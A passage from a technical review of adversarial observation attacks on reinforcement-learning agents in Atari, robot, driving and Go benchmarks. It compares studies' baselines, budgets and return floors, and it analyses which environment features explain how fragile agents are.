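With zero as the return floor, the normalised drop is 81% on the highway and 76% in the merging task. The DQN driver in *RoAd-RL* lost 3% under the same kind of attack. *RoAd-RL* cites the 2025 paper but does not discuss the disagreement.

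The attack budget is the most obvious possible explanation for the difference, but the 2025 paper does not state it. The 2025 driver also rarely crashed without an attack, so an attack could worsen its performance much more. Its rewards can't have been the defaults, which give returns between 0 and 40. With a mean of 30.63, such returns would have a standard deviation of at most 17, but the paper reports 21. The two returns are therefore not on the same scale. The rise in collisions from 3% to 50% does not depend on that scale, and it shows that an observation attack can make a competent highway driver crash.

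The filters in the 2025 paper also did better than those in *RoAd-RL*. One adds random noise, another is an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce observations from normal driving), and the third keeps only the main patterns of variation in such observations. Each helped somewhat, but feeding the agent the average of their outputs helped much more, perhaps because their errors partly cancel out. However, Mohan and colleagues did not report how the filters affect a driver that is not under attack, and several filters in *RoAd-RL* made such a driver perform worse.

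PPO drivers can also be sensitive to changes in their input. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) trained PPO agents with five random seeds on highway-fast-v0, a version with less traffic and shorter drives. Random noise lowered their return from about 30 to 10 as its standard deviation rose from 0 to 0.5. Agents trained with noise still earned more than 18 at the highest level. That level is ten times the largest budget in *RoAd-RL*, so the result doesn't show that PPO drivers fail under small changes. But it suggests that the row of perfect scores is due to the particular agent tested, rather than to PPO or the task.

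*Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) partly supports the idea that observation attacks are relatively weak on highways. Unlike *RoAd-RL*, which never alters the traffic itself, it compares attacks on the observation with attacks on the environment in this simulator. It finds that the observation attacks do less harm and attributes this to their acting only through the agent's own behaviour. Among the attacks on the environment, those computed from a network's gradients worked better at small sizes and trained adversaries worked better at large ones. At small sizes, a trained adversary gains so little that training can hardly separate its effect from ordinary variation in traffic. The comparison is only relative, so a driving agent may still be vulnerable to the weaker attacks.

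*Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses PGD with a budget of 3/255, about 0.012, in highway, merging, roundabout and intersection tasks, and reports mean scores. At the intersection, one defended agent scored 8.0 without an attack and 9.0 under PGD, but 7.5 under an attack with a worst-case policy. As with the PPO lander, a higher score under one attack does not show that an agent is safe from others.

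A driver may also need accurate observations more during training than afterward. *FullCycle*, by Ma, Cai and colleagues, applied FGSM throughout a DQN driver's training in the same simulator. The share of successful drives fell from 43.9% to 0.6%, and the average drive shortened from 40 actions to 15.

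## What the attacks are compared with

The attacks in *RoAd-RL* hardly affected the three highway drivers. Mohan and colleagues tested no learned adversary and reported neither a random-noise result nor a return floor, so it is unclear whether the drivers were robust, the attacks were weak, or the drivers had little return to lose. Most studies of attacks on agents lack at least one of these comparisons. The table lists what the main studies compared, and a dash marks a missing comparison.

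| Study | Environment and victims | Clean reference | Random baseline | Return floor | Rival attacks | Victims trained to resist | Budget | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (2017) | four Atari games; DQN, A3C, TRPO | return | – | rules (Pong) | FGSM in three norms, transferred FGSM | – | from 0.001, pixels 0–1 | return |
| Lin and colleagues (2017) | five Atari games; DQN, A3C | return | – | rules (Pong) | attack on every step | – | 0.007, pixels 0–1 | return, share of steps attacked |
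| Tekgul and colleagues (2021) | three Atari games; DQN, PPO, A2C | return | noise | rules (Pong) | FGSM, several masks | SA-DQN | up to 0.05, pixels 0–1 | return |
| Sun and colleagues (PA-AD, 2021) | eight Atari games, four robots; DQN, A2C, PPO | return | noise | rules (Pong); – for robots | six | SA-PPO, ATLA, PA-ATLA | 0.0002–0.005 for pixels, 0.05–0.15 for robots | return |
| *Adversarial Policies* (2019) | robot contests; self-play agents | normal opponent | random and motionless opponents | no wins | – | retrained runner | legal moves | win rate |
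| Tseng and colleagues (2024) | Go; KataGo and a transformer | a copy of the victim wins half | – | no wins | cyclic and gift attacks | three defences | share of victim's computation | win rate |
| Shi and colleagues (2024) | ANYmal; two controllers | speed error | random pushes | a fall in every trial | human attackers | retrained controller | 3°, 15 N, 0.5 m/s | falls |
| Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) | cars, drones, MetaDrive; safe agents | return and cost | noise | – | Max-cost, Max-reward | several | 0.003–0.20, raw values | safety cost |
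| Buddareddygari and colleagues (2021) | CarRacing; actor-critic | return over 25 steps | random patterns | – | – | – | 0.9 in 8% of the image | return, action error |
| Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) | left turns; PPO, SAC, TD3, FNI-RL | return and collisions | random target, but still PGD | a car that never moves | forced accelerations | – | two or three steps per drive | collisions, return |
| Pan and colleagues (2022) | two Atari games, two robots, TORCS; DQN, DDPG | return | noise in TORCS only | rules (Pong) | FGSM, queries, reused changes | – | 0.005–0.01; 0.05–0.10 in TORCS | return |
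| Mohan and colleagues (2026) | LunarLander, highway-v0; DQN, PPO, SAC | return | – | – | FGSM, PGD, JSMA | filters only | 0.005–0.05 | area under the return curve |

### Noise and the return floor

All these victims have a clean reference of some kind, but it is of little use if the victim plays badly. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hussenot and colleagues altered each frame of Space Invaders to steer a DQN agent towards chosen actions. The agent then played almost as well as Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN. A victim's clean return can therefore be far below what the same network could earn with different inputs, and changing its actions does not necessarily lower its return.

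Comparing an attack with random noise of the same size shows how much of the harm a random disturbance would also have done, and how much depends on the attack's chosen direction. In Sun and colleagues' robot experiments, the drop in return under noise was 35% as large as under the strongest attack for Hopper, 40% for Walker2d, 21% for HalfCheetah and 5% for Ant.

Noise usually matters less in Atari. In 12 of the 13 pairs of game and victim that Sun and colleagues tested, it removed less than 4% of the clean return. The exception was the DQN agent in Seaquest, which lost 23%, nearly a third of what it lost to PA-AD. Each score is an average over 1,000 episodes, so the Seaquest loss is unlikely to be chance. A study that skips the noise baseline because noise usually has little effect on Atari agents could be wrong about a particular agent.

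The random baseline has to match the type of attack. A printed pattern should be compared with a random print, an adversarial opponent with one that moves at random, and a timed attack with the same number of perturbations at random moments. Lin and colleagues did not test the random-timing baseline.

Comparing a victim's return with the lowest possible return, or floor, shows how much further an attack could have lowered it. PA-AD drove the DQN agent in Pong to the floor of −21 at a budget of 0.0002, so no stronger attack or larger budget could have reduced the score further. Attacks can be ranked only at budgets where at least one of them leaves the victim above the floor.

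Win rates and collision rates have a built-in floor because they must lie between 0% and 100%, but robot returns have no such limits. With zero as the floor, the strongest attacks caused normalised drops of 109% on HalfCheetah and 145% on Ant, because returns fell below zero. The return of a robot acting at random would be a more meaningful floor and could be measured without any training, but the floors in the table come from the rules, the reward formula or the measure itself.

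### Rival attacks and what they cost

If a victim survives an attack, the victim may be robust or the attack may be weak. Trying a stronger attack helps to tell which, but many attacks don't work in every domain. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the FGSM attack from Huang and colleagues required discrete actions, and Robust Sarsa required continuous ones. The attack that steers the victim towards its lowest Q-value required a network that outputs Q-values, which A2C lacks. Only random noise, maximal action difference, SA-RL and PA-AD appear in both the Atari and the robot results.

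Rival attacks also differ in how much computation they use. Schott and colleagues suggest adding it up as

$$S=T_{\text{exec}}\,(N_f c_f+N_b c_b)+T_{\text{init}}\,(N'_f c_f+N'_b c_b).$$

$T_{\text{exec}}$ is the number of attacked steps, and $T_{\text{init}}$ is the number of steps used to prepare the attack. $N_f$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of forward and backward passes through a network at each attacked step, and $N'_f$ and $N'_b$ are the corresponding numbers at each preparation step. The compute for a backward pass, $c_b$, is about twice that for a forward pass, $c_f$.

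If a forward pass takes one unit of compute and a backward pass takes two, FGSM uses 3,000 units to attack every step of a 1,000-step episode, and PGD with ten iterations uses 30,000. A learned attacker that makes one forward pass per step uses only 1,000 units during the episode. But if it was first trained for 20 million steps, like the opponents in *Adversarial Policies*, with one forward and one backward pass per step, the training used 60 million units, as much as PGD uses in 2,000 episodes.

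Lin and colleagues' timed attack needed far more computation than running FGSM on every step would, even though they attacked only a quarter of the steps. They used Carlini and Wagner's method, which Schott and colleagues estimate takes thousands of backward passes per observation.

The AttackBench benchmark for image classifiers gives every attack the same number of passes through the model, but Schott and colleagues note that it does not support reinforcement learning. The Go studies come closest to this practice because they report each attacker's computation as a share of the victim's.

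### Victims trained to resist

Attacking a robustly trained victim shows whether training can remove a weakness, but only if the attack is newly designed for that victim. The result applies only to the kind of attack tested. Schott and colleagues report that Erdem and Üre trained some agents against altered observations and others against altered actions. Both groups of agents remained vulnerable to an attacker who split one budget between observations and actions.

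Averaging results across attacks can also hide an agent's weakness. Sun and colleagues rank robust agents by their average return across five attacks, one of which is random noise. On Walker2d, SA-PPO averages 3,259 and ATLA 3,178, so SA-PPO looks more robust. Without the noise result, the averages are 2,857 and 2,991, and the order reverses. ATLA's worst score is also higher, at 1,224 against 1,042. Noise is a useful baseline for judging an attack, but including it in a robustness average raises an agent's score for withstanding something not meant to be a strong attack.

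### Customary comparisons and budgets

Each domain has its own habits.

| Domain | Usual comparisons | Scale | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | FGSM, PGD, timed attacks | pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.0002 to 0.01; up to 15/255 against defended agents |
| Simulated walking robots | maximal action difference, Robust Sarsa, learned adversaries | each reading divided by its standard deviation | 0.05 to 0.15 |
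| Driving from lists of numbers | collision rates under FGSM, PGD and learned attacks | set by the simulator | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| Driving by camera | random patterns; collisions and lane departures | pixels in part of the image | almost any colour |
| Contests and Go | ordinary and random opponents | observations stay accurate | legal moves |
| Legged robots | random pushes | physical units | a few degrees or newtons |

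The numbers in the last column mean different things in different environments. A budget of 0.05 allows a change of about 13 grey levels in an Atari pixel, but a twentieth of a standard deviation in a Walker2d reading. That budget is standard for Walker2d, but it is 250 times what PA-AD needed to make a DQN agent lose every point in Pong. The changes also add up across 28,224 inputs in Pong and only 17 in Walker2d.

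Dividing every input by its standard deviation would not solve the problem. A background pixel in Pong never changes, so its standard deviation is zero and any change to it would count as infinitely large. A limit on the change to each observation also doesn't determine the total change over an episode, because a robot's episode can offer 1,000 chances to attack, while a left turn in a driving task offers at most 30.

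Schott and colleagues describe which norms suit which observations. For pixels, researchers usually use $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$, or limit the number of changed pixels to imitate a faulty camera. For lists of numbers on different scales, they can limit the change to each number separately. Schott and colleagues add that changes to such lists tend to do more harm than changes to pixels, because each number conveys more information than a pixel. Altering one number can make a neighbouring car appear to be somewhere else, and a large enough change can leave the victim without the information it needs. The task is then unsolvable, so the victim's failure is not evidence that its network is fragile.

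Equal numbers can also hide different norms, as they do in *RoAd-RL*.

### How common the gaps are

The surveys only partly cover what attacks are compared with. Wu and colleagues tabulate 24 papers on attacks, including many on attacks during training. They list each paper's algorithms, environments, attacker access and target, but not its budget, noise baseline or return floor. Three of the papers cover both Atari and MuJoCo, one covers both robot manipulation and highway driving, and none covers Atari, robots and driving together.

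In the same survey, Wu and colleagues cite evidence that minor changes to the state can cause "accuracy drops of up to 40-60%" in well-trained agents, but they do not give the environment, the size of the changes or a floor. The figure means little without these details, and it is also unclear what accuracy refers to, since agents are normally scored by return.

Schott and colleagues classify attacks by what they alter, their goal, and the access and computation they need. Their tables of attacks also have no columns for noise or floors. Readers therefore can't tell from either survey how many studies ran these baselines, though the missing columns suggest that researchers in the field don't treat the baselines as standard information.

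Shared benchmarks are starting to appear. Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, complain that researchers usually study one kind of uncertainty and test it in one-off environments. Their suite has more than sixty tasks in control and robotics, safe reinforcement learning and multi-agent learning, and it can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment itself. They do not list Atari among the areas covered. Schott and colleagues consider this suite and a similar one built on MuJoCo promising but less mature than the tools for image classifiers. Mohan and colleagues' library lets users add random-noise attacks, and they plan to add adversarial training, but their published benchmark has no results for either.

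### The smallest sufficient set

To compare how fragile agents are in different domains, a study would need at least five measurements for each victim:

1. its return without an attack
2. the return of an agent acting at random in the same environment
3. its return under noise that randomly adds or subtracts the full budget, at several budgets
4. its lowest return under several attacks tuned against it, at the same budgets
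5. its return when a learned attacker replaces its actions outright, at as many steps as the other attacks use

The fifth measurement separates the environment's part in a failure from the network's. Sun and colleagues point out that an observation attack in effect replaces the victim's policy with another one. The environment alone determines how much return the victim loses under a given replacement, while the network determines which replacements the attacker can bring about within the budget. If forced actions ruin the victim's performance but altered observations do not, either the network is robust to the attack or the attacker has failed to find the right change. If both do about equal harm, as in the left-turn experiments by Fan, Lei and colleagues, the result mostly reflects the environment.

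Testing several budgets gets around the lack of a common scale. Suppose that $\epsilon_{\text{noise}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$ are the smallest budgets at which noise and the best attack each cause a normalised drop of 50%. Their ratio,

$$\rho=\frac{\epsilon_{\text{noise}}}{\epsilon_{\text{attack}}},$$

has no unit, so it can be compared between pixels and joint angles. Kos and Song's results in Pong suggest a ratio of very roughly 20 to 50. A single budget per robot, as in most MuJoCo studies, is not enough to calculate it. The ratio should also rise with the number of inputs, by a factor of about $\sqrt n$ in the linear estimate, so a high value in Atari would not by itself show that the agent had learned a worse policy.

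Showing that training can remove the weakness requires a sixth measurement, which tests a robustly trained victim against a new attack. The comparison also requires several separately trained victims in each domain, preferably all trained with PPO, which can handle both discrete and continuous actions. The standard deviations that Sun and colleagues report describe variation between episodes, not between training runs.

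Contests only partly fit this scheme. They have no observation budget, so $\rho$ is undefined, and attacks must be compared with random, motionless and normally trained opponents instead of noise. Their normalised drops can still be compared with those from other domains if the study names the opponent used for the clean reference.

Sun and colleagues' experiments come closest to this standard for Atari and robots. They include noise, several rival attacks and robustly trained robots, but not random-action returns or forced actions. They also use DQN and A2C victims in Atari but PPO victims on the robots, so the training algorithm changes along with the environment.

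## Which features of an environment explain the differences

Atari games, robot tasks and driving simulators differ in many ways at once, so a gap between two results rarely has one obvious cause. Separating two factors in an observation attack helps narrow down the possible causes. Sensitivity is how far a change within the perturbation budget can move the victim's action, and impact is how much return the changed action loses.

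An exact formula connects them. Suppose the attack makes the victim take action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Let $V(s_t)$ be the return the victim would expect from that state if the attack stopped, and $Q(s_t,a_t)$ the return it would expect if it took $a_t$ before the attack stopped. Then

$$\text{lost return}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(V(s_t)-Q(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

where the average covers the states that the victim reaches under attack. Each bracket is the price of one action. The formula holds because $Q(s_t,a_t)$ equals the expected reward at step $t$ plus $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$. Neighbouring terms in the sum therefore cancel, leaving the clean return minus the return under attack.

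How easily an attack changes an agent's actions depends mainly on the network, its input and the attack budget. The environment mainly determines how much reward the agent loses per mistake, as Sun and colleagues also argue, but an agent that recovers well from mistakes loses less.

The environment also affects how sensitive an agent is to attack. In the grid world that Zhang and colleagues built in 2021, the victim had no neural network but still walked into a trap because adjacent cells required different moves. Any good policy has to respond to small changes in state where neighbouring states call for different actions.

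The training method alone can change a result almost completely. Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked Atari agents using PGD with a budget of 1/255. In BankHeist, the ordinary DQN agent lost 96% of its score and an SA-DQN agent lost 19%. In Freeway the losses were 100% and 30%, and in Pong the ordinary agent lost every point while the SA-DQN agent lost none. Without an attack, the two agents scored nearly the same in each game. Features of the environment can therefore explain only part of the variation between studies. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) targets sensitivity to the input directly, using policy networks that limit how fast the output can change.

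### A bound too loose to predict results

The 2020 paper also contains a bound that multiplies the two links. $\tilde V$ is the return under the strongest attack, and $B(s)$ is the set of observations the attacker may show in state $s$.

$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

$$\alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

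$D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. $\max|R|$ is the largest possible size of a single reward.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 9,900 and $\alpha$ is 19,802. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. The bound exceeds 200, and is therefore uninformative, once the attacker can shift the action probabilities by about 1%. For a torque drawn from a normal distribution, moving the mean by a fortieth of the standard deviation is enough. At $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha$ is 182 and the bound becomes uninformative at a shift of about 11%.

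The problem is worse for DQN, which always plays the action with the highest estimated value. The distance is therefore 0 if the attack leaves that action unchanged and 1 if it doesn't. A single state in which the attacker can change the action raises the bound to 19,802, even if that state hardly matters.

The bound was useful for training, since it led Zhang and colleagues to the SA-PPO penalty. It also includes some of the right factors, namely sensitivity, the size of the rewards and how heavily future rewards are discounted. But it has no term for how easily an agent can recover from a mistake, so two tasks with the same rewards and discount factor get the same $\alpha$ even if recovery is easier in one of them.

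### Six explanations, ranked

The table ranks six possible explanations by the strength of the evidence for them.

| Feature | Acts mainly on | Closest thing to a controlled test | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the reward is paid | price | the same attacked agents, scored in three ways | measured |
| An opponent | both links | the same runner, with its opponent visible or hidden | measured |
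| Recovery from errors | price | the same algorithms on seven tasks of fixed length | partly measured |
| Discrete or continuous actions | both links | PPO with both kinds of action on one task | partly measured |
| Size and type of observation | sensitivity | the same attacks and budget on two robots | plausible |
| Similarity of successive observations | sensitivity | none | plausible |

"Measured" here means that researchers changed the feature, or something close to it, and kept the rest fixed. A measured feature may not explain most of the gap between, say, Pong and Hopper.

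### How the reward is paid

Scoring is the easiest feature to isolate, because researchers can score the same attacked episodes in several ways. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) does this for agents that charge and discharge a building's battery. The simulator, CityLearn, uses recorded weather and electricity data. Each agent observes 31 variables, such as temperature, solar output and price.

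The table shows how much a PGD attack raised electricity consumption, daily peaks in demand, and ramping, which measures how abruptly demand changes. The attack had a budget of 0.03 for most inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each measure is relative to the same building without a trained controller, and lower values are better.

| Agent | Consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 20 discrete actions | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
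| PPO, continuous actions | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.156 |
| SAC, continuous actions | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.123 |

The SAC agent looks by far the most fragile when agents are scored on daily peaks, and the most robust when they are scored on ramping. Every column uses the same agents and the same attack, so the order reverses only because the score changes.

Reward rules vary much more across the main benchmarks than these three measures do. A Pong agent loses one point for each missed ball, while a Go program gets no reward for 200 good moves if it then loses a ring of stones. The left-turn driving agents also crashed more often than their returns suggested.

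How a game awards points no longer matters when the attacked agent fails completely. PA-AD reduced DQN agents to the lowest possible score in both Pong and RoadRunner, though the two games award points for quite different things.

Rescoring finished episodes with a different reward rule shows how the measure affects the result, but not how an agent trained on that reward would have behaved. The reward rule shapes what the victim learns during training, and it also shapes what a learned attacker does. For example, an attacker rewarded for lowering ANYmal's return learned to keep the robot upright because this earned it more reward.

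### The presence of an opponent

Gleave and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment on any of the six features. They masked the runner's view of the adversarial blocker and changed nothing else, and the blocker's win rate fell from 86% to 1%.

Having an opponent doesn't necessarily make a task fragile. Agents' performance collapses under tiny changes to the image both in Pong, which has a computer-controlled opponent, and in Breakout, which has none. ANYmal fell over with no other agent in the simulation. In Sumo Humans, the adversary did worse against two of its three victims than ordinary opponents did.

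Contests are difficult to compare with other tasks because an opponent changes the true state as well as the observation. The victim agents in the robot contests and in Go had also learned by self-play, which may be the real source of their weakness.

A further test could show whether the adversary has to react to the runner to win. Researchers could record the adversary's movements in games it won, then replay them against the same runner from slightly different starting positions. If the runner still fell, the movements alone would be enough to beat it. Otherwise, the adversary must have been responding to the runner as it moved.

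### Whether the victim can recover

Forcing only a few actions can ruin a TORCS driver or a Hopper agent, which suggests that some tasks give an agent no chance to recover. However, the counts of forced actions came from different attacks and different agents.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured recovery more directly. They made one tiny change, of $10^{-4}$, to the state of a simulated system and tracked how far the disturbed run moved away from the undisturbed one. The maximal Lyapunov exponent gives the rate:

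$$\lambda=\lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{\hat s_0\to s_0}\ \frac1t\ln\frac{|s_t-\hat s_t|}{|s_0-\hat s_0|}$$

If $\lambda$ is negative, the two runs converge. If it is positive, the gap between them grows exponentially until the system's range of movement limits it. At $\lambda=0.1$ per step, a gap would grow 10,000-fold in about 92 steps.

Young and Pugeault trained agents with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 (which learns a model of its environment and trains inside it) on seven tasks, with three agents for each pairing of algorithm and task. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps, so a fall could not end it early. With SAC and TD3, $\lambda$ was negative on the three simple tasks: moving a point to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up. With all three algorithms, it was positive on the other four: making a two-legged robot stand, walk or run, and making the cheetah robot run. In one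 walking test, tilting the robot's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start visibly changed the SAC agent's course after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied considerably.

An agent that did nothing had an exponent of zero in every task, so the instability came from the trained controllers and not from the simulated bodies alone. Dreamer V3's exponent was positive even on the simple tasks, so the ability to recover evidently depends on the agent as well as the environment. Its reward on those tasks was still stable because it kept circling through states that all gave high reward, so leaving its original path did not lower its reward.

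The walking tasks also involve more joints and more complicated movement than the simple ones, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of recovery. A need for rhythmic movement can't be the whole explanation, since the two-legged robot was unstable even when it only had to stand. Young and Pugeault disturbed the true state only once, in no particularly harmful direction, so their exponents can't predict the damage from repeated attacks on an agent's observations.

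*ARB4WM* tests recovery under attack by altering observations for only half of an episode. It covers 20 robot tasks and four agents of the Dreamer family, and finds that early attacks are especially harmful. The agents may be failing to recover, but an early error also has more of the episode left in which to reduce reward.

### When a fall ends the episode

Recovery is easy to confuse with the effect of the rule for ending an episode. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) lists default settings under which episodes in Hopper, Walker2d and Ant end when the body's height leaves a set range. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) points out that this rule makes the return almost a linear function of episode length, and switches it off for Hopper and Ant.

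Hopper's results fit this description. If an unattacked agent earns its 3,167 points over 1,000 steps, it earns about 3.2 per step, so its 160 points under PA-AD correspond to roughly 50 steps of normal hopping. Ant's results do not fit, because PA-AD reduced its return to −2,580 even though Ant has a similar rule by default. Keeping Ant moving backwards lowered its return more than tipping it over would have, so the rule limited the loss only when the attack caused a fall.

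Nobody appears to have attacked the same agent with the ending rule on and off. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021), which does not study attacks, notes that without the rule the survival bonus adds the same total whatever the robot does (1,000 points for Hopper and the walker, and 5,000 for Humanoid, a full-bodied robot). Returns with and without the rule are therefore not comparable. Retraining without the rule would also produce a different and probably worse victim, since neither of the two algorithms in that experiment learned to walk without it. A fair test would train the victim with the rule, freeze its policy, switch the rule off only for the attack, and leave the bonus out of the score.

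### Discrete or continuous actions

In the building experiment, Broda-Milian and colleagues trained PPO on the same task with continuous and with discrete actions, which comes close to isolating the effect of action type. Under attack, consumption rose about four times as much for the continuous agent (0.104) as for the discrete one (0.025).

Part of the reason may be that small perturbations can leave a discrete agent's action unchanged. An altered observation may raise the agent's score for a slightly higher charging level without making that level the highest-scoring option, while a continuous agent would charge slightly more.

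Changing the discrete agent's action often did little harm. Two attacks that tried only to cause a different action succeeded at about 99% of steps, but they raised consumption from 0.88 to just 0.91 and 0.93. The agent usually charged the battery slightly more or less than it should have. Another attack aimed for the most harmful action at each step and raised consumption to 3.27, but it needed changes to the observation about ten times as large.

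Broda-Milian and colleagues' own attack is intermediate, designed to make the agent discharge when it would have charged, or the reverse, by any amount. With a budget of 0.05, the attack reversed 96% of the SAC agent's decisions and 26% of the discrete PPO agent's. Consumption rose to 1.24 for the SAC agent and 0.96 for the PPO agent.

Atari results suggest the opposite, since agents that choose from a short list of joystick commands fail when pixels change by a fraction of a grey level. In Pan and colleagues' five tasks, too, agents with discrete actions did worse under attack than those with continuous ones. The order of the actions could explain the difference. The building agent's neighbouring charging levels have nearly the same effect, whereas "left" and "right" in a game have opposite effects even when they are adjacent on the list. If so, the building agent is protected because its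 most likely mistakes are small, and a continuous steering angle might offer some of the same protection.

The comparison within PPO also has problems. The continuous agent kept settling on a policy that hardly used the battery, and it needed a different reward and 80 times as many training episodes to reach a similar level of consumption. Broda-Milian and colleagues also chose the attack's settings while testing it on the SAC agent, which may have made the attack less suited to the discrete agent. The discrete agent's advantage almost disappears for ramping, where the two PPO agents differ by only 0.014. It is reasonable to conclude that discrete actions made the agent more robust for consumption on this task, but the evidence comes from one building and from agents trained differently.

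### The size and type of the observation

According to the linear estimate, the more inputs an agent has, the more an attack that aligns all its changes outperforms random noise. Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked PPO agents on Hopper and Humanoid with the same set of attacks and the same budget of 0.075, so their results allow a fairly close comparison of the two environments.

| Robot | Inputs | No attack | Random noise | Strongest attack |
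|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Noise removed 8% of Hopper's return and none of Humanoid's, as the estimate would suggest. The strongest attack removed 77% of Hopper's return and 83% of Humanoid's, a small difference given that its theoretical advantage over random signs is 3.3-fold for Hopper and 19-fold for Humanoid. These results suggest that extra inputs weakened the noise more than they strengthened the attack.

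Broda-Milian and colleagues found that random noise needed almost ten times the budget of a one-step gradient attack to change as many of the building agent's actions, even though the attacker computed the gradient on a substitute network. The linear estimate of this ratio for 31 inputs is about 6. For Kos and Song's Pong agent, the measured ratio was at least 20 and the linear estimate was 42. The ratio was higher for the agent with more inputs, but two agents are too few to establish a trend.

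Results can differ just as much on a single robot, as they did for the PPO and SAC agents on Ant. On Hopper, Sun and colleagues report that noise removed 34% of the return, while Zhang and colleagues found 8% at the same budget. The clean returns and their standard deviations match to the nearest point, so both papers probably tested the same agent but drew the noise in different ways. If the choice of noise can quadruple its effect, ranking robots by their response to noise requires a much stricter protocol than these studies used.

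Gleave and colleagues' two sumo contests don't isolate the effect of the robots' observations, because the robots also differed in their number of legs.

Comparing pixels with joint readings is also difficult because the same attack may not work equally well on both. *SEBA* attacks agents that perform five MuJoCo tasks from camera images. It reports that PA-AD and a learned black-box attack, both designed for short lists of numbers, become weaker when the victim sees images. A robot controlled from images could therefore look robust only because the standard robot attacks are poorly suited to images. To test this, researchers would have to train agents on images and on joint readings for the same task, then tune an attack for each, which no attack study seems to have done.

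### Similarity between successive observations

An attacker can often compute one change and reuse it on many frames. The obvious explanation is that successive frames look alike. This similarity might explain why, in Pan and colleagues' experiments, a reused change ruined the TORCS driver's performance but not HalfCheetah's at the smaller budget, although the two budgets were far from equal.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) gives reason to doubt the obvious explanation for the differences between environments. The paper tests DQN-type agents in six Atari games for "high-sensitivity directions", which are patterns of change that sharply lower an agent's return even though random changes of the same $\ell_2$ length hardly affect it.

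Korkmaz computes a pattern for one randomly chosen frame and adds it to every frame of a different episode or a different game. The patterns come from Carlini and Wagner's method and from an elastic-net method that concentrates the change on fewer pixels. The table gives the impact, which is the drop in score, normalised using the score of an agent that always picks the worst action as the minimum.

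| Game | Random noise | New pattern for each frame (elastic-net) | One pattern, other episode (elastic-net) | One pattern, other game (elastic-net) | One pattern, other game (Carlini and Wagner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
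| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

An adversarial pattern taken from one game can make an agent fail in another game that looks nothing like it. Similarity between successive frames can't explain why the pattern is reusable in those cases.

A simple model shows how reuse can work without any resemblance. Suppose the agent scores each action $a$ by a weighted sum $w_a^\top s$ and picks the highest score. Adding $\epsilon w_b$ to the observation raises the score of action $b$ by

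$$w_b^\top(s+\epsilon w_b)-w_b^\top s=\epsilon\lVert w_b\rVert_2^2,$$

which does not depend on $s$. If the other actions' weights point in sufficiently different directions, their scores rise by less, so a large enough $\epsilon$ makes $b$ win in every state. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reads the shared directions in the same spirit, as a sign that trained policies are approximately linear.

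The model covers reuse within one game, where the weights stay the same. Reuse between games requires different agents to have learned similar weights. The evidence doesn't establish Korkmaz's conclusion that the shared directions are part of the learning environment, meaning that the games themselves contain the fragile features. The agents also shared a family of algorithms and the same type of network, either of which could produce similar weights. The result also depends on the attack method. With Carlini and Wagner's method, the pattern from another game had no more effect than noise in three of the six games. Since all the victims played Atari games, the experiments can't show whether robots or driving agents share such directions.

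Robust training did not remove the shared directions. Patterns computed on ordinary agents had an impact of 1.0 on a robustly trained agent in Pong, 0.76 in BankHeist and 0.40 in RoadRunner. But the robust agents had trained against small changes to every pixel, and an attacker under an $\ell_2$ limit can change a few pixels by much more.

### Why the same mistake repeated can cost more

JamesBond shows that an attack's impact depends on how harmful the resulting mistakes are, even when the attacker looks only for sensitivity. A single pattern from another episode had an impact of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for computing a new pattern for every frame, which should be the stronger attack. Korkmaz traced the difference to the agent's actions. The new patterns caused a different mistake each time, while the fixed pattern kept pushing the agent towards one particular action. Repeating that action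 kept its jumps too short to clear obstacles.

In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions became the same one, and the agent got stuck in a position from which almost any other action would probably have freed it. In such games, mistakes partly undo each other only when they vary. The attacker didn't plan this repetition, so a reused pattern can by luck do more harm than a fresh one. This may also explain some of the odd results for transferred attacks on robots.

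### Changing the frame skip

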